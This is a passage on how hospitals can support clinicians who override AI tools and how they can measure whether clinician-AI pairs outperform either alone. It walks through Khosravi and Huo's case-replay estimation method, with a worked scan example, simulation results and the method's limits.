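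Clinicians' authority to overrule a tool depends partly on hospital policy. They will hesitate to do so if each override requires a written defence or counts against them in a ranking, and the mock-juror results are another reason to hesitate. A hospital can state in writing that it will support a reasoned override even when the AI turns out to have been right. Clinicians' ability to intervene also depends on timing, since a drug warning is of little use after the patient has left with the drug.

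*Institutional Approval Is Not Public Authorization* asks institutions to specify who reviews AI-assisted decisions, when, with what information and with what power to reverse them. A clinic that wrote this down for 30 patients a day would quickly learn whether it had enough staff for the reviews. If not, it could limit the AI's comments to the cases where they matter most.

### Replaying cases to find what the assisted result hides

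After launch, a hospital sees only the results clinicians get with the AI's help. Those results could become worse than the AI's alone, or no better than the clinician's alone, without anyone noticing. Khosravi and Huo propose replaying a random sample of cases with only the clinician or only the AI. In all six sets of readings they examined, assisted clinicians did worse than the model alone.

The hospital begins with a pilot, a small set of cases that the pair, the clinician alone and the AI alone all complete. From the pilot it builds a formula that predicts, for any later case, how each would have scored alone. It then gives every later case a known probability of a replay by the clinician and another of a replay by the AI. The gain over the AI is the average of these case scores:

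- Case not replayed: pair's result − predicted AI result
- Case replayed: pair's result − predicted AI result − (actual AI result − predicted AI result) ÷ replay probability

The last term corrects the prediction. If the replay probability is 0.2, the hospital sees the correction for only one case in five, so it multiplies each one by five.

Suppose the pair gets 840 of 1,000 scans right, and the pilot suggests that the AI alone would get 80% right. The hospital reruns 200 of the scans with the AI alone, which gets 176 right, 16 more than the 160 predicted. Scaled up to 1,000 scans, that is 80 more than the predicted 800, so the AI alone would have got about 880 right. The pair's estimated gain over the AI is therefore −4 percentage points. The pilot's poor prediction makes this estimate noisier but does not bias it, because the reruns correct for the error.

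If the pair is right and the AI wrong, or the reverse, on 12% of the scans, the margin of error around that −4-point difference is almost 5 points either way, so the two could still be equally good. Replaying all 1,000 scans would reduce the margin to about 2 points.

An AI replay takes few resources, so a hospital can often replay every scan with the AI. But at five minutes each, 200 clinician replays would take nearly 17 hours, on top of the pilot. Khosravi and Huo's method sets the probabilities of a replay to suit the hospital's resources. It raises them for cases where the missing result is hard to predict and for whichever comparison, with the clinician or with the AI, is harder to settle. It lowers them where a replay takes more resources. Every case must have some chance of a replay, because a hospital can't correct its predictions for a kind of case it never replays.

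Under their rule, the hospital concludes that the pair is better only if the lower confidence limits of both gains are above zero. In simulations where one comparison was much harder than the other, the method correctly reached that conclusion 77% of the time, compared with 65% for a standard way of spending the same budget. When the two comparisons were equally hard, it did so 39% of the time, compared with 44% for the standard method, partly because a small pilot can give a misleading picture of where to spend the budget. In a test built on real chest X-ray readings, with the averages shifted to make the decision close, the method had a smaller typical error than the standard one. But at a fifth of the cost of a full replay, its typical error was still about as large as the gain being measured.

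The method also assumes that the hospital can find out the right answer for every result it scores. For a scan, that may take a biopsy or months of follow-up. The clinicians who do the replays have been working with AI, so their scores show how well they would manage without it now, rather than how well they managed before it arrived.

Replaying past cases works best for scans and photographs, because the image stays the same. It can't show what would have happened to a sepsis patient without the alert, because the patient's later test results already reflect the treatment that followed the alert. To find out, the hospital would have to turn the alert on in randomly chosen wards and compare patients' outcomes there with those in the other wards.
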